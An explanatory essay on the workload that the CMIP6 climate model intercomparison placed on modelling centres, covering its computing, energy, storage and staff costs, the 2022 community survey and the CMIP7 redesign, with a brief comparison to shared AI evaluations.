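# The burden of CMIP6, the redesign of CMIP7, and how to keep a shared AI evaluation small

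## What CMIP asks of climate modelling centres

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), climate modelling centres around the world run the same simulations, each with its own model, and publish the results in one format. CMIP is part of the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates climate research across countries. It started in the mid-1990s and runs in phases, each with its own list of simulations. The sixth phase, CMIP6, is nearly complete, and the seventh is under way. *Contributions to Climate Science of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Carlson and Eyring, 2016) estimates that dozens of centres and 1,000 or more researchers take part. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, relies heavily on the resulting papers. CMIP is separate from the IPCC, though people often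 take it for a branch of the panel.

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice into grid cells and calculates, in short time steps, how heat, air and water move among them. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) lists the components of these models as equations of motion and thermodynamics, plus the interactions among radiation, clouds and aerosols (fine particles in the air). Models that add chemistry and a carbon cycle are called Earth system models.

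An experiment is one prescribed simulation. The protocol fixes the inputs and the length of the run, and the centre supplies the model. Modellers call an input that drives the simulation a forcing, such as the concentration of greenhouse gases in each year, the sun's output, or the aerosols from volcanic eruptions. The length of a run is measured in simulated years, meaning years of model time. Simulated years are also the usual measure of how much computing an experiment needs, since 500 of them take roughly ten times the computing of 50 with the same model. Because weather is chaotic, centres often repeat an experiment from a different starting state, and each repetition is called an ensemble member.

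The model calculates far more numbers than anyone could store, so the centre saves and publishes only selected quantities, called output variables, such as rainfall or surface air temperature. Each is saved at a stated interval, such as monthly, daily or every six hours. The data request is the list of variables wanted from each experiment.

### One centre's work for CMIP6

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, took part in CMIP6 with ACCESS-CM2, which couples models of the atmosphere, land surface, ocean and sea ice. Mackallah, Dix and colleagues report in *ACCESS-CM2 CMIP6 simulations and their performance* that the agency used it to run the small set of experiments required of every participant and four high-priority projections of the future.

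A participating centre first collects the forcings, which are model inputs such as solar variation, volcanoes and land use. In CMIP5, the previous numbered phase, centres often found their own. A NOAA laboratory and a NASA laboratory used different datasets for all three of these inputs in the same historical experiment, so a difference between their results could have come from the models or from the inputs. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, reports that a companion project addressed this from 2016 by collecting one set of forcing files and publishing it for all participants.

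Next the centre runs the model under fixed conditions until its climate stops drifting much, a stage called spin-up. The control simulation then starts, holding greenhouse gases, land use and everything else at their 1850 values for a recommended minimum of 500 years. In CSIRO's *CMIP6 Archive* the control run covers model years 950 to 1449 (the numbering is arbitrary). Two 150-year experiments branch off from it at year 950. The first raises carbon dioxide at once to four times its 1850 level and keeps it there, which lets researchers estimate how much the model would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The second raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year, compounded, so that it doubles after about 70 years and quadruples after about 140. The control has to continue at least as far past the branching point as any experiment that researchers will compare with it, because some slow drift always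 remains and they need the matching years of control to subtract it.

The centre also simulates the period from 1850 to 2014 with the forcings as they actually changed, and runs the atmosphere and land alone from 1979 to 2014 with observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The protocol paper, *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016), sets the minimum lengths of the five simulations at 500, 150, 150, 165 and 36 years. The total is 1,001 simulated years, excluding the spin-up and any optional experiments.

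A model writes output in its own layout, so the centre must then rewrite all of it into standard files, one variable to a file, with prescribed names, units and descriptions. This is called "CMORization", after the software that many centres use for it. CSIRO published its files through the Australian node of the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of about 30 sites from which anyone can download data. Centres must also document their models in a common template. Users also find mistakes after the files are published. As of November 2024, the CMIP6 error register held 462 issues, and the centres had resolved more than half by adding information or by correcting and remaking the files. Fewer than a quarter of the participating groups used the register, which Durack and colleagues attribute to its being voluntary and to data managers' lack of time.

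### How the request grew

Most of the figures below are from Durack and colleagues. The higher CMIP5 count is from Mackallah, Juckes and colleagues (2026), in *CMIP7 Data Request*.

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Variables requested | Size of archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | 23 | about 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | 28 | about 500 gigabytes |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 143 | 39 terabytes |
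| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37, or about 120 | 986 | 1.5 petabytes |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | 2,062 | over 16 petabytes |

(There was no formal CMIP4. The organisers skipped the number, partly so that CMIP5 would match the IPCC's fifth report.)

CMIP5 introduced forecasts for the next ten years or so, which centres started from many different years. Durack and colleagues list all these forecasts under a single name. Counting each start year separately probably explains most of the gap between their CMIP5 count and the other paper's 120. For CMIP6, the two papers differ by only one variable, 2,062 against 2,063.

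At least five figures for the number of CMIP6 experiments are in circulation. Three of them are counts of a growing list at different dates. Eyring and colleagues gave about 190 in 2016, when the phase was still a plan. *Requirements for a global data infrastructure in support of CMIP6* (Balaji, Taylor and colleagues, 2018) gave 287, taken from the online register of experiments in August 2018. By March 2020 the register listed 322, after researchers had added experiments on, among other things, the effect of the COVID-19 lockdowns on emissions. The figures 294 and 312 may be counts from the same register between those two dates, though this is uncertain. The count to use for the phase as a whole is 322, or about 300.

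The list of variables grew so much partly because the models came to include chemistry, ecosystems and a carbon cycle, and so produced more kinds of output, and partly because the people drawing up the list changed. For CMIP1, the few scientists who organised the project decided which variables to archive. CMIP5 was the first phase to coordinate experiments from several independently managed groups, and the organisers imposed even fewer limits for CMIP6. One advisory board, which represented people who study the impacts of climate change, requested about 477 variables.

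No single person could carefully review the resulting request, as Durack and colleagues concede. No modelling group supplied 185 of the 2,062 variables, and 562, including those 185, came from two groups or fewer. That leaves little to compare, so those requests were largely wasted. The longer list still brought in much more usable data, as the number of variables supplied by at least three groups rose from about 670 in CMIP5 to 1,500 in CMIP6.

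### The CMIP6 design

After CMIP5, the designers of CMIP6 spent two years consulting the modelling centres and the users of the data. Eyring and colleagues report that the project was already taxing the centres' resources so heavily that many could not consider running every proposed experiment. The designers therefore required only a small set of experiments and made the many others optional.

The required part, or "entry card", consists of the five simulations in CSIRO's case. Four of them form the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, *Klima* being German for "climate"), and the fifth is the historical simulation from 1850. The DECK experiments are meant to change as little as possible between phases, so that researchers can compare generations of models. The designers also chose runs that centres perform anyway while developing a model. I think this is the cleverest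 feature of the design, because it adds little computing to a centre's routine work.

The entry card is a bit more work than it sounds, though. A centre should repeat it for every configuration of its model that it uses elsewhere in CMIP6, and a change of resolution counts as a new configuration. An Earth system model that will run with both prescribed carbon dioxide concentrations and prescribed emissions needs a second control run and a second historical run, which add 665 simulated years. One ensemble member meets the requirement, but Eyring and colleagues "strongly encourage" at least three for the historical simulation.

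Everything else in CMIP6 comes from model intercomparison projects, or MIPs. A MIP is usually a set of experiments on one scientific question, such as how clouds respond to warming, proposed by researchers interested in that question. The CMIP Panel, the committee in charge of the design, called for proposals in April 2014, received close to 30 and endorsed 21. Four of these had no experiments of their own and needed only additional output from other experiments. The other 17 accounted for the about 190 experiments in the original plan, and for 40,000 simulated years.

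Two more MIPs had joined by 2018, bringing the total to 23. Durack and colleagues count 22 because they exclude the four that only requested output and include the DECK and two late additions as separate MIPs.

Each MIP sorts its experiments into priority tiers, with Tier 1 the highest. About half of the 40,000 simulated years were in Tier 1, so the high-priority optional work alone required about twenty times as many years as the entry card. To be endorsed, a MIP also had to avoid overlap with other experiments, present a plan for analysing the results, and show that about eight centres were committed to running all of its Tier 1 experiments. Each endorsed MIP ended up attracting at least ten.

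That last test keeps out experiments the centres don't want, but it applies to each MIP separately, and none of the ten endorsement criteria limits the total. Twenty proposals can each find eight willing centres and still add up to more than any one centre can run. The list also kept growing after endorsement, from 190 experiments to 322.

Durack and colleagues describe participation beyond the entry card as "totally elective". A centre could join every MIP or none. The organisers wanted to remove the pressure centres had felt in CMIP5 to run everything.

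### Who asks and who pays

Centres that take part in CMIP pay for their own computing and staff, most of them from a national research budget. In 2018, Balaji and colleagues found that national agencies funded the shared data network piecemeal, if at all, and that several critical pieces of software depended on volunteers and "shoestring budgets".

CMIP's forerunner, an atmosphere-only comparison that began in 1989, consisted of a single experiment of ten simulated years, and the American programme that organised it gave participants time on a US government supercomputer. In the early phases of CMIP, the people who ran the simulations also analysed them. Anyone who wanted another variable would have had a fair idea of the work involved, because they would have done some of it themselves.

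Since CMIP3, anyone has been able to download the output. This has greatly benefited science, and most of the analysis now takes place outside the centres. Dunne and colleagues write that the modelling community bears most of the burden of investment, while the credit goes to those who analyse the output in the scientific literature. Someone who proposes a further experiment may get a paper out of it but mostly does not pay for the run.

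Centres are free to refuse CMIP's requests and they benefit from taking part, but I think this only partly removes the problem. Outside researchers find errors in their models for free, and since CMIP6 each dataset has had a citable identifier from the moment of publication, so that users can give the centre credit. Credit of this kind was the centres' main request after CMIP5. But centres also take part, and keep to the IPCC's timetable, partly because they know the IPCC will draw on the results. A national centre that sat out the high-profile experiments would be conspicuous. And a right to refuse does not help much with a list of 2,062 variables if nobody at the centre has time to work out which ones matter.

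About 16 of the 322 CMIP6 experiments, most of them required runs or projections of the future, account for some 90% of the recorded downloads. This is a rough guide to demand, because the records cover only some of the data sites. A specialised experiment with thirty users may still settle an important question. But each simulated year of the less popular experiments took the centres as much computing as a year of the popular ones.

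People who want competing AI developers to run common evaluations look at CMIP because the incentives are similar. Participation would be mostly voluntary for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, those companies would bear much of the cost, and many outside researchers would propose additional tests. CMIP has three decades of experience with a list of experiments that grows in this way. However, its participants are mostly public research institutions that want their results published, and an AI company may well not want that.

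## Measuring what participation costs

A centre that takes part in CMIP pays for computing, staff and storage, and it loses time while its jobs wait for a shared supercomputer. Computing is by far the best measured of these. In *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science* (2024), Acosta, Palomas and colleagues report figures for 33 model configurations, which 14 institutions ran for CMIP6 on 14 machines. A configuration is one version of a model at one resolution. Most of the institutions belong to a European consortium, but American, Indian and Brazilian institutions also contributed.

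The institutions used 12 metrics that an earlier group designed for climate models in 2017. These cover speed, the use of computing, energy and memory, and the overhead of writing output, but not staff time. Each institution reported that its machine's variability was below 10%. Reporting errors could be far larger. Some of the first figures differed from the rest by orders of magnitude, so the institutions were asked to check them and given help with the recalculation.

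### Computing and energy

A supercomputer has thousands of processor cores, and one core in use for one hour is a core-hour. The computing cost of a model follows from its speed and the number of cores it occupies:

core-hours per simulated year = cores × 24 ÷ simulated years per day

EC-Earth3, a European model, simulated 15.2 years a day on 768 cores at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, using 1,213 core-hours per simulated year.

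Among models with both an atmosphere and an ocean, the figure ranges from 379 core-hours for a low-resolution German model to 588,931 for the highest-resolution version of HadGEM3, a British model. Resolution accounts for much of that gap. A low-resolution version of HadGEM3 on the same machine needed 12,198 core-hours, about a fiftieth as much. Extra processes also add core-hours. UKESM1, an Earth system model built on HadGEM3, needed 20% more than HadGEM3 on the same grid at the Met Office, Britain's weather and climate service.

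Simulated years are a good measure for comparing two experiments at one centre but a poor one for comparing centres, because the computing time per simulated year varies so much between models. A new 100-year experiment would take 38,000 core-hours with the coarse German model and 59 million with the finest HadGEM3.

Centres can also run a model faster by using more core-hours per simulated year. The Met Office ran UKESM1 on 2,880 cores at 4.3 simulated years a day. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), a British research funder, ran it on 720 cores of a different machine at 2.02 years a day. The Met Office got about twice the speed from four times the cores, so it used nearly twice as many core-hours for each simulated year. The difference in machines may explain some of this, but Acosta and colleagues find the same pattern across the low-resolution models. A tight deadline therefore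 probably increases the core-hours needed for the same experiment.

Part of the computing goes into coupling, which means making the model's components work together. The atmosphere and the ocean typically run on separate groups of cores and exchange data at intervals, and whichever finishes first sits idle until the other catches up. The metric for this is

coupling cost = (T × P − Σ t × p) ÷ (T × P)

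where T and P are the running time and the number of cores of the whole model, and t and p are the same quantities for each component. Suppose a model takes 10 hours on 1,000 cores, and its atmosphere keeps 700 cores busy for all 10 hours while its ocean keeps 300 busy for 8. The components account for 9,400 of the 10,000 core-hours, so the coupling cost is 6%. Most institutions reported between 5% and 15%. Four of the 16 configurations with a figure came out above 20%.

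Writing the output to disk also takes computing time. At the Met Office it added 2 or 3% to the core-hours, while at NERC, which ran some of the same models, it added between 19% and 41%. The data are not enough to tell whether the machine or the output settings caused the difference.

For energy and carbon, Acosta and colleagues use two formulas:

energy = useful simulated years × joules per simulated year

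carbon footprint = energy × conversion factor × data-centre overhead

Useful years are those that produced data of scientific value, whether the centre shared the data or only analysed them itself. The conversion factor is the greenhouse gas emitted per megawatt-hour of the centre's electricity, and the overhead covers cooling and similar uses. The Met Office used 26.7 terajoules, or about 7,400 megawatt-hours. Multiplying that by a conversion factor of 87 kg per megawatt-hour and an overhead of 1.35 gives about 870 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The eight institutions with a carbon figure emitted 1,692 tonnes in total, just over half of it from the Met Office.

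The footprint depends heavily on where the electricity comes from. IPSL, a French climate institute, used seven times as much energy as the EC-Earth consortium but had almost the same footprint, 172 tonnes against 165, because its supply emitted 50 kg per megawatt-hour and EC-Earth's emitted 357. NERC's footprint counts as zero because of a green tariff, although its runs used about 600 megawatt-hours. The entry for CMCC, an Italian centre, is probably a mistake. It lists 329 tonnes for fewer than 1,000 simulated years, which Acosta and colleagues suspect is an overestimate. The centre's energy figure implies about 220 watts per core, compared with about 10 for EC-Earth3, so it may be too high by a factor of ten or more.

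A bigger problem is counting only useful years, since spin-up and discarded runs also use electricity. IPSL simulated 165,000 years to get 75,000 useful ones. CNRM-CERFACS, another French group, used 365 million core-hours, of which 160 million went into useful runs. The Norwegian group used 80 million, of which 27 million went into useful runs. At these three centres, total computing was two to three times the useful part.

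The 1,692 tonnes are about twice the yearly footprint of the Barcelona centre's earth science department, which has around 80 people. An anonymous referee of the paper guessed from a rough calculation that air travel for CMIP had emitted a similar amount or more.

### Waiting for the machine

Most centres share a supercomputer with other users, so their jobs often queue before they start. Centres measure the delay by comparing a model's speed while it is running with its speed over the whole experiment, including waits. Half of the institutions lost less than 20% of their speed to waiting. The Norwegian model NorESM2-LM lost the most. It simulated 13.84 years a day while running but only 3.03 over the whole experiment, a loss of 78%.

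The paper's abstract attributes the 78% to queues, but they are probably only part of the reason. Some institutions counted only queueing, while others also counted machine failures and the time spent managing the workflow. Acosta and colleagues estimate that queueing alone causes losses of 10 to 20%, and they think the institutions with losses above 20% had counted more than queueing.

Much of the delay depends on the machine and how busy it is. The coarse version of HadGEM3 ran at about 4 simulated years a day at both the Met Office and NERC, but over the whole experiment the Met Office achieved 3.55 simulated years a day and NERC 1.06. These figures exclude other delays, such as waiting for forcings that arrive late.

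### The cost of 1,000 simulated years

The experiments required for CMIP6 add up to almost exactly 1,000 simulated years, so this is roughly the minimum a model must run to take part. EC-Earth3 needs 1,213 core-hours per simulated year, or about 1.2 million core-hours in total. The runs take 66 days at 15.2 simulated years a day, and 101 days at the 9.87 years a day that the Barcelona centre actually achieved. The model used 44.1 million joules per simulated year, which comes to about 12 megawatt-hours for the full 1,000 years.

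The table compares this with UKESM1 at the Met Office, calculated the same way. The price of €0.02 per core-hour comes from CMIP (2026), which used it as representative in a statement on the rising cost of simulations.

| For 1,000 simulated years | EC-Earth3, Barcelona | UKESM1, Met Office |
|---|---|---|
| Core-hours | 1.2 million | 16.1 million |
| Days at running speed | 66 | 233 |
| Days at achieved speed | 101 | 278 |
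| Energy for computing | 12 MWh | 166 MWh |
| Energy with data-centre overhead | 17 MWh | 224 MWh |
| CO2 equivalent | 6 tonnes | 19 tonnes |
| Computing at €0.02 per core-hour | €24,000 | €321,000 |

The day counts are for a centre that does one run at a time. A centre with enough cores can do several at once, but the 500 years of the control simulation have to run in sequence, which alone takes UKESM1 139 days at its achieved speed.

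Spin-up takes additional computing time. *Implementation of U.K. Earth System Models for CMIP6* (Sellar, Walton and colleagues, 2020) reports that UKESM1 needed 500 simulated years with the full model, after separate runs of 5,000 years for the ocean and 1,000 for the land. At the speeds above, the 500 years add 8 million core-hours and 139 days before the control can start. *ACCESS datasets for CMIP6* (Mackallah, Chamberlain and colleagues) reports 3,000 years of spin-up for Australia's ACCESS-ESM1.5, which is three times the length of the required experiments. A centre would do some of this anyway while developing a new model.

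Even so, the minimum cost of taking part looks modest for a national research centre. Most of the computing goes into optional experiments and repetitions. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) ran 130 experiments in more than 1,000 separate runs. *A new end-to-end workflow for the Community Earth System Model (version 2.0)* (Mickelson, Bertini and colleagues, 2020) puts the total at over 37,000 simulated years and 190 million core-hours, which would cost about €3.8 million at the same price per core-hour. The Australian group chose to run the historical simulation and four projections 40 times each with ACCESS-ESM1.5, for a total of about 20,000 simulated years, some twenty times the required amount.

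The Met Office's CMIP6 runs had used 52,625 core-years (about 460 million core-hours) by 2020, compared with around 920 for its CMIP5 experiments. Sellar and colleagues warn that the machines and models differ, so the 57-fold increase is only a rough comparison. They attribute the increase to higher resolution, more detailed models and CMIP's larger scope, so a shorter list of experiments would have avoided only part of it.

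Higher resolution could raise costs much further. CMIP estimates that a model with a grid of about a kilometre costs about €25,000 per simulated year. One such year costs about as much as all 1,000 years simulated with EC-Earth3.

### Storing and preparing the output

Models write far more data than centres publish. The Met Office's runs had produced nearly 14 petabytes in the models' own format by 2020, and Sellar and colleagues expected to publish around 5 petabytes from all the British runs. The data network keeps copies of the published files at several sites. Durack and Mizielinski (2022), in *CMIP6*, put the archive at 24.5 petabytes in November 2022, including 10.8 petabytes of copies.

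The volume per simulated year depends on how much of the data request a centre fills. E3SM, an American modelling project, publishes about 130 variables from each of its coupled simulations, at 3 gigabytes per simulated year. NCAR's 600 terabytes of formatted data average about 16 gigabytes per simulated year. The EC-Earth consortium prepared about 600 terabytes, as much as NCAR's whole formatted contribution, for a single request to supply researchers who run regional climate models.

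Preparing model output for publication can take as long as running the simulations. In CMIP5, NCAR needed about 18 months to run its simulations and 18 more to process and publish the data. Although it was the first group to finish its simulations, it was the last to finish publishing, according to *Using Parallel Python Tools to Postprocess Data for CMIP6* (Mickelson and Paul, 2018).

The slowest step was regrouping the model's output by variable. The model writes a file for each point in time, containing many variables, but users want a file for each variable, covering many points in time. NCAR's old software opened and closed a file for every combination of variable and point in time. Ten years of monthly atmospheric data contain 120 months and 493 variables, so the conversion required about 118,000 openings and closings and took five and a half hours. The new software split the variables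 among 144 parallel processes and finished in four and a half minutes. With this and other changes, NCAR published about six times as much data as it had for CMIP5, in a third of the time.

The Met Office faced a similar jump. *Multi-platform data delivery workflows for CMIP6 and beyond* (Mizielinski, Hogan and colleagues, 2018) reports that two servers prepared the office's 80 terabytes of CMIP5 data, each handling about 60 gigabytes a day. For CMIP6 the office expected to submit 1.5 petabytes, which would have taken those servers 34 years to prepare.

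### Staff time

NCAR had two full-time employees build the new tools to a three-year deadline, so up to six person-years went into software before it could publish at the new speed. It then gave each of the 20 people who would run the experiments an individual training session of about two hours, and helped them monitor their runs. The amount of such work depends little on how many experiments a centre runs. A centre that runs only the required experiments can manage with slower tools, but it still has to produce standard files, and it spreads that work over fewer simulated years. Cutting experiments from a protocol reduces computing roughly in proportion, but probably saves much less staff time.

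Sharing tools helps up to a point. The members of EC-Earth use common software to set up experiments and format output, and they divide the simulations among several machines, so they have to check that the model's results are statistically consistent across machines. The Met Office planned for its British, Korean and New Zealand partners to process their own output on a shared cluster, using part of its software. It didn't have the resources to support everyone and didn't want to answer questions about data it hadn't produced.

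Five groups reported their total staff effort to Acosta and colleagues, measured as the number of full-time staff multiplied by the months they spent running the simulations. CMCC, with fewer than 1,000 simulated years, reported only 7 person-months. The table gives rough costs for the other four, which also reported their total core-hours. The computing column includes all core-hours, even those for spin-up and discarded runs, at €0.02 each. The staff column assumes €8,000 per person-month, which is a guess at salary plus overheads.

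| Group | Person-months | Core-hours | Computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNRM-CERFACS | 450 | 365 million | €7.3 million | €3.6 million |
| IPSL | 200 | 320 million | €6.4 million | €1.6 million |
| NorESM2 | 150 | 80 million | €1.6 million | €1.2 million |
| EC-Earth | 115 | 46 million | €0.9 million | €0.9 million |

On these assumptions, staff account for between a fifth and a half of the combined cost, and for more where computing is cheaper. The true share is probably higher, because the definition covers running the simulations and may leave out much of the work before and after them. At the Met Office, the code that prepared the forcings went through a scientific review and then a technical one. Staff also built automatic checks for output files missing from the tape archive, and tests that a model could stop and restart without changing its results, since a simulation takes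 months and a supercomputer usually limits each job to a day. Sellar and colleagues describe this work but do not report the hours it took. There is also no common figure for the time spent documenting models or correcting published files.

Most of the groups with figures are also large and European. Figures from a small centre, where the same two people may run the model and format the output, could be quite different. Many values are missing even for the 12 metrics, partly because the institutions lacked the time to collect them.

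CMIP now wants centres to measure more. It argued in a 2026 statement that computing costs, including which experiments are disproportionately expensive, should inform its planning of experiments. But the reporting guidelines for CMIP7, *Metrics to quantify performance, energy and CO₂ footprint of CMIP7 simulations* (2026), dropped the word "mandatory" in January 2026 and now only strongly recommend that centres collect the figures. The guidelines cover performance, energy and carbon, so staff time will probably remain the least known cost.

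## Finding out what the centres objected to

Figures for how much work CMIP6 took don't show which parts of it the centres minded most. In early 2022 the organisers asked about this in a survey open to anyone with a connection to CMIP, and received 318 responses. The designers of CMIP7 cite the survey as a reason for asking less of the centres, but late input data bothered far more respondents than the size of the project did.

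### The questionnaire

CMIP had run a smaller survey after CMIP5. The organisers sent it to 101 representatives of modelling groups, MIPs, data services and other bodies, and about half had replied by October 2013. *Synthesis WCRP Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 5 (CMIP5) Survey* (Eyring and Stouffer, 2013) lists many of the modelling groups' answers in one column and the users' in another.

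Lamarque, Arblaster and colleagues planned the next survey in *CMIP6 Survey*. They thought many of the CMIP5 concerns were "still valid" and saw little point in asking the same questions again. They wanted to reach modelling groups, infrastructure providers, the people behind the MIPs and forcings, and data users, and they left open whether to run one survey or several. By December 2021 they had settled on one. It went through many drafts to suit such different respondents, according to *Update on CMIP7 planning and the CMIP-IPO* (Lamarque, 2021).

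WCRP's *CMIP Community next steps survey* takes 10 to 20 minutes. Respondents rate aspects of CMIP6, including "Size and scale" and "Number of MIPs", on a five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied", and can add comments. There is no question about computing costs or staff time. Respondents may answer for themselves or for an institution, and may tick several roles, such as modelling centre and data analyst.

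In its call for responses, CMIP said it particularly wanted to hear from users of the data. *CMIP6 Community Survey Outcomes* (O'Rourke, 2022) reports that 85% of respondents were in high-income countries. Nearly half were in Europe and a quarter in North America, compared with 4% in Africa and 3% in South America.

### The complaints

Most respondents liked the basic design. The choice of DECK experiments satisfied 87% of them, and the core variables satisfied 78%. They also strongly supported keeping a small required set alongside the MIPs. The most common complaint was that forcings arrived late, with 45% dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Delays to the inputs for ScenarioMIP, the MIP that projects future climate, were especially troublesome because of the IPCC's deadline. Some commented that CMIP had become too large, but only 14% were dissatisfied with its size.

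The table sets the main complaints in O'Rourke's summary beside the changes that respondents wanted.

| Part of the work | Complaint | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | So many MIPs and experiments that they burdened the centres | Fewer experiments, and a critical review of the MIPs |
| Forcings | Late delivery | Central coordination with proper funding |
| Data request | Long, complex, hard to interpret, too many versions | A shorter, simpler request with fewer updates |
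| Post-processing | Considerable work to put output into standard files | Automated processing on the data network |
| Documentation | Complicated forms, often incomplete and little used | A review and redesign |
| Timetable | Heavy pressure to meet the IPCC's deadlines | A core tied to the IPCC, with specialist MIPs free to run later |

Of these, the documentation forms may have brought the least benefit for the work they took. Durack (2023), in *CMIPnext*, counts 48 institutions in CMIP6. According to Durack and Mizielinski, by November 2022, four years after CMIP6 data began to appear, 24 groups had described their models, 16 had described their machines and performance, and four had completed the conformance part. Centres found the forms a burden and few people used them, but the climate service providers who did want the information complained about the gaps.

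Some survey respondents wanted fewer experiments and others proposed new MIPs. Some may have done both, since it is easy to want a shorter list overall and one more experiment in one's own field. O'Rourke's slides mark the contradiction with an exclamation mark. The questionnaire is partly responsible, because it had a question about what themes a new MIP should cover but none about which experiments to drop. Its question about what to "leave behind" from earlier phases was only general.

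The same thing had happened in 2013, when both modelling groups and users suggested fewer simulations. Respondents to the same survey also listed many missing experiments, including runs to attribute past climate change that would need more than ten ensemble members each. The pressure to expand also came from the modelling groups, which would have to do the work. In its annual report, CMIP (2023) says that they asked for continued support as its activities broadened.

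### Whether the 14% speaks for the centres

If everyone answered the question about size, 14% would be about 45 of the 318 people, which is close to the number of institutions in CMIP6. The result could have come from one unhappy person at almost every centre and nobody else, or from mild discontent spread evenly among centres and users.

O'Rourke gives the percentages for all respondents together, so they do not show which of these is closer to the truth. A count of respondents by role would not show it either, because many scientists at modelling centres also analyse CMIP data and could tick both boxes.

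The question is also ambiguous. Someone who wanted a larger CMIP could be dissatisfied with its "size and scale", and so could an overworked data manager. A researcher who only downloads data has good reason to be satisfied with a large archive. The 14% is therefore weak evidence that the centres found the size of CMIP6 acceptable, and equally weak evidence that users' answers masked the centres' objections.

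The 2013 survey is more helpful because it separates the two groups. The modelling groups suggested cutting simulations from both the required core and the optional tiers. The users also wanted a small core and fewer simulations, but for a different reason. A long list overwhelmed many centres, and the resulting gaps in the table of models and experiments made many interesting questions hard to analyse.

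The same kind of gap appeared in the output of CMIP6. Durack and Mizielinski ranked the models by the number of variables archived from the historical simulation. The first model had 673 and the twentieth had 346, but only 53 variables were available from all twenty. A longer request can mean less usable data for a researcher who needs the same variables from many models.

So the disagreement was not simply between centres that wanted less and users who wanted more. But the users in 2013 were mostly insiders who knew how CMIP worked, such as the chairs of MIPs and working groups. The open survey of 2022 probably reached more people who had only downloaded the results.

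Later accounts make stronger claims than the percentages support. *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data from the Coupled Model Intercomparison* (Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, 2025) says a community consultation showed it was "unsustainable" for centres to carry on as in earlier phases. The 14% does not show this, but the written comments or later conversations with centres may have. Several of the paper's authors also work at modelling centres and would know the problem at first hand.

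O'Rourke's summary of the survey uses the words "burden" and "pressure", as do Dunne and colleagues in the CMIP7 protocol paper. "CMIP fatigue" does not seem to be the centres' own term for all this.

### Size or lateness

One explanation is that CMIP6 was too big. Dunne and colleagues write that its rapid expansion into new areas of science considerably increased the burden on centres, despite efforts to harmonise the requests. Durack's 2023 summary of the survey calls the burden "huge" and lists reducing the number of experiments as the response.

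Download records also suggest that some of the work was unnecessary. *CMIP6 data usage* (Lavoie, Carreric and colleagues, 2026) compares the volume of data available for each variable with the volume downloaded. For just over a quarter of the 1,811 variables with records, people downloaded less data than was available, so some of those files were probably never downloaded. But the records leave out people who use the data on shared national systems, as 38% of the survey's respondents did.

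The other explanation is that the centres could have managed the list if the inputs had arrived on time and the instructions had been clear. This fits the gap between 45% and 14% better. Durack and Mizielinski summarised the same survey for the panel in charge of CMIP's data infrastructure. They put "Timeliness" at the top and list the burden of 24 MIPs under it, along with the late data request, the errors and delays in the forcings, and the IPCC's deadlines.

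Problems with the forcings led to three releases, in December 2016, May 2017 and October 2017. The IPCC's cut-off for submitting papers on the physical science was 31 December 2019. A centre that could start with the first release had three years to run its simulations and get papers written about them, while one that needed the third had 26 months.

UKESM1 would take almost 14 months to run 500 years of spin-up and the 1,000 required years one after another at the speeds the Met Office achieved. That fits into 26 months but doesn't leave much time for the analysis, and the optional experiments have to share what remains.

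The forcings were late, and centres were also late in finalising their models. The second delay was the main worry at a CMIP6 workshop in Barcelona in March 2019, nine months before the cut-off. The University of Reading (2019) reported that it was holding up the core simulations and putting pressure on groups that had promised many more simulations for particular MIPs. Researchers who wanted to analyse the results also had to wait until there were enough models to compare.

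A rushed schedule can also create work. For CMIP7, a German modelling project reported to DKRZ, the national climate computing centre, that the condensed schedule had left a new land-surface module immature when the model code was frozen. The project therefore decided to go ahead with two variants of the model, which is partly why it expected to use more computing time. It also moved computing planned for 2027 into 2026.

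The two explanations are hard to separate by comparing phases. CMIP5 had far fewer experiments than CMIP6 and about half as many variables, but respondents to its survey still complained both that the forcings came "very late" and that there were too many experiments. No recent phase has had a long list and punctual inputs, so nobody knows how the centres would have coped with that combination.

The individual complaints are more informative. Delivering the forcings on time would not have reduced the number of files to reformat or forms to fill in. A shorter list of experiments would not by itself have made the forcings arrive sooner, and even centres that ran only the required experiments had to wait for them. The delay affected every centre, while the length of the list mattered most to those that took on a lot of optional work, which may be why lateness was the more widespread complaint.

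*Evolving The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) To Better Support The Climate* (Hewitt and Dunne, 2024) blames both the number of experiments and the late inputs, which seems right. With a fixed deadline, a delay does more damage when more work has to follow it, so cutting experiments helps even if the inputs are late again. But the survey doesn't support cutting experiments without also addressing the delays.

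The IPCC deadline itself is a third candidate. Stevens (2024), in *A Perspective on the Future of CMIP*, argues that the demand for climate services has increased CMIP's "operational burden" so much that serving the IPCC has become its driving force. Without the deadline, late forcings would mostly have just delayed results. Respondents still wanted to keep some alignment with the IPCC and to let the specialist MIPs run on their own timetables.

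The deadline also helps explain why the right to refuse gave the centres so little relief. In 2013, modelling groups had suggested splitting CMIP into several MIPs so that each group could join only those that interested it. CMIP6 did this, but groups complained about the burden again. According to Dunne and colleagues, this was because the organisers had combined the requirements of the many MIPs into one list, which came across as a single "monolithic request", and because the centres were eager to finish everything in time for the IPCC report. Durack and Mizielinski's notes on the survey include a reminder to stress that only the DECK is compulsory. The CMIP5 survey had already recorded a feeling that "doing more was better", despite the priority tiers.

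### Asking the people who do the work

Anyone designing a shared protocol should survey the people who do the work separately from the people who use the results. For the first group, one reply per institution is better than an open link, which could bring twenty replies from a large centre and none from a small one. Each reply should draw on more than one person, because the scientist who agrees to an experiment may not be the one who has to format its output.

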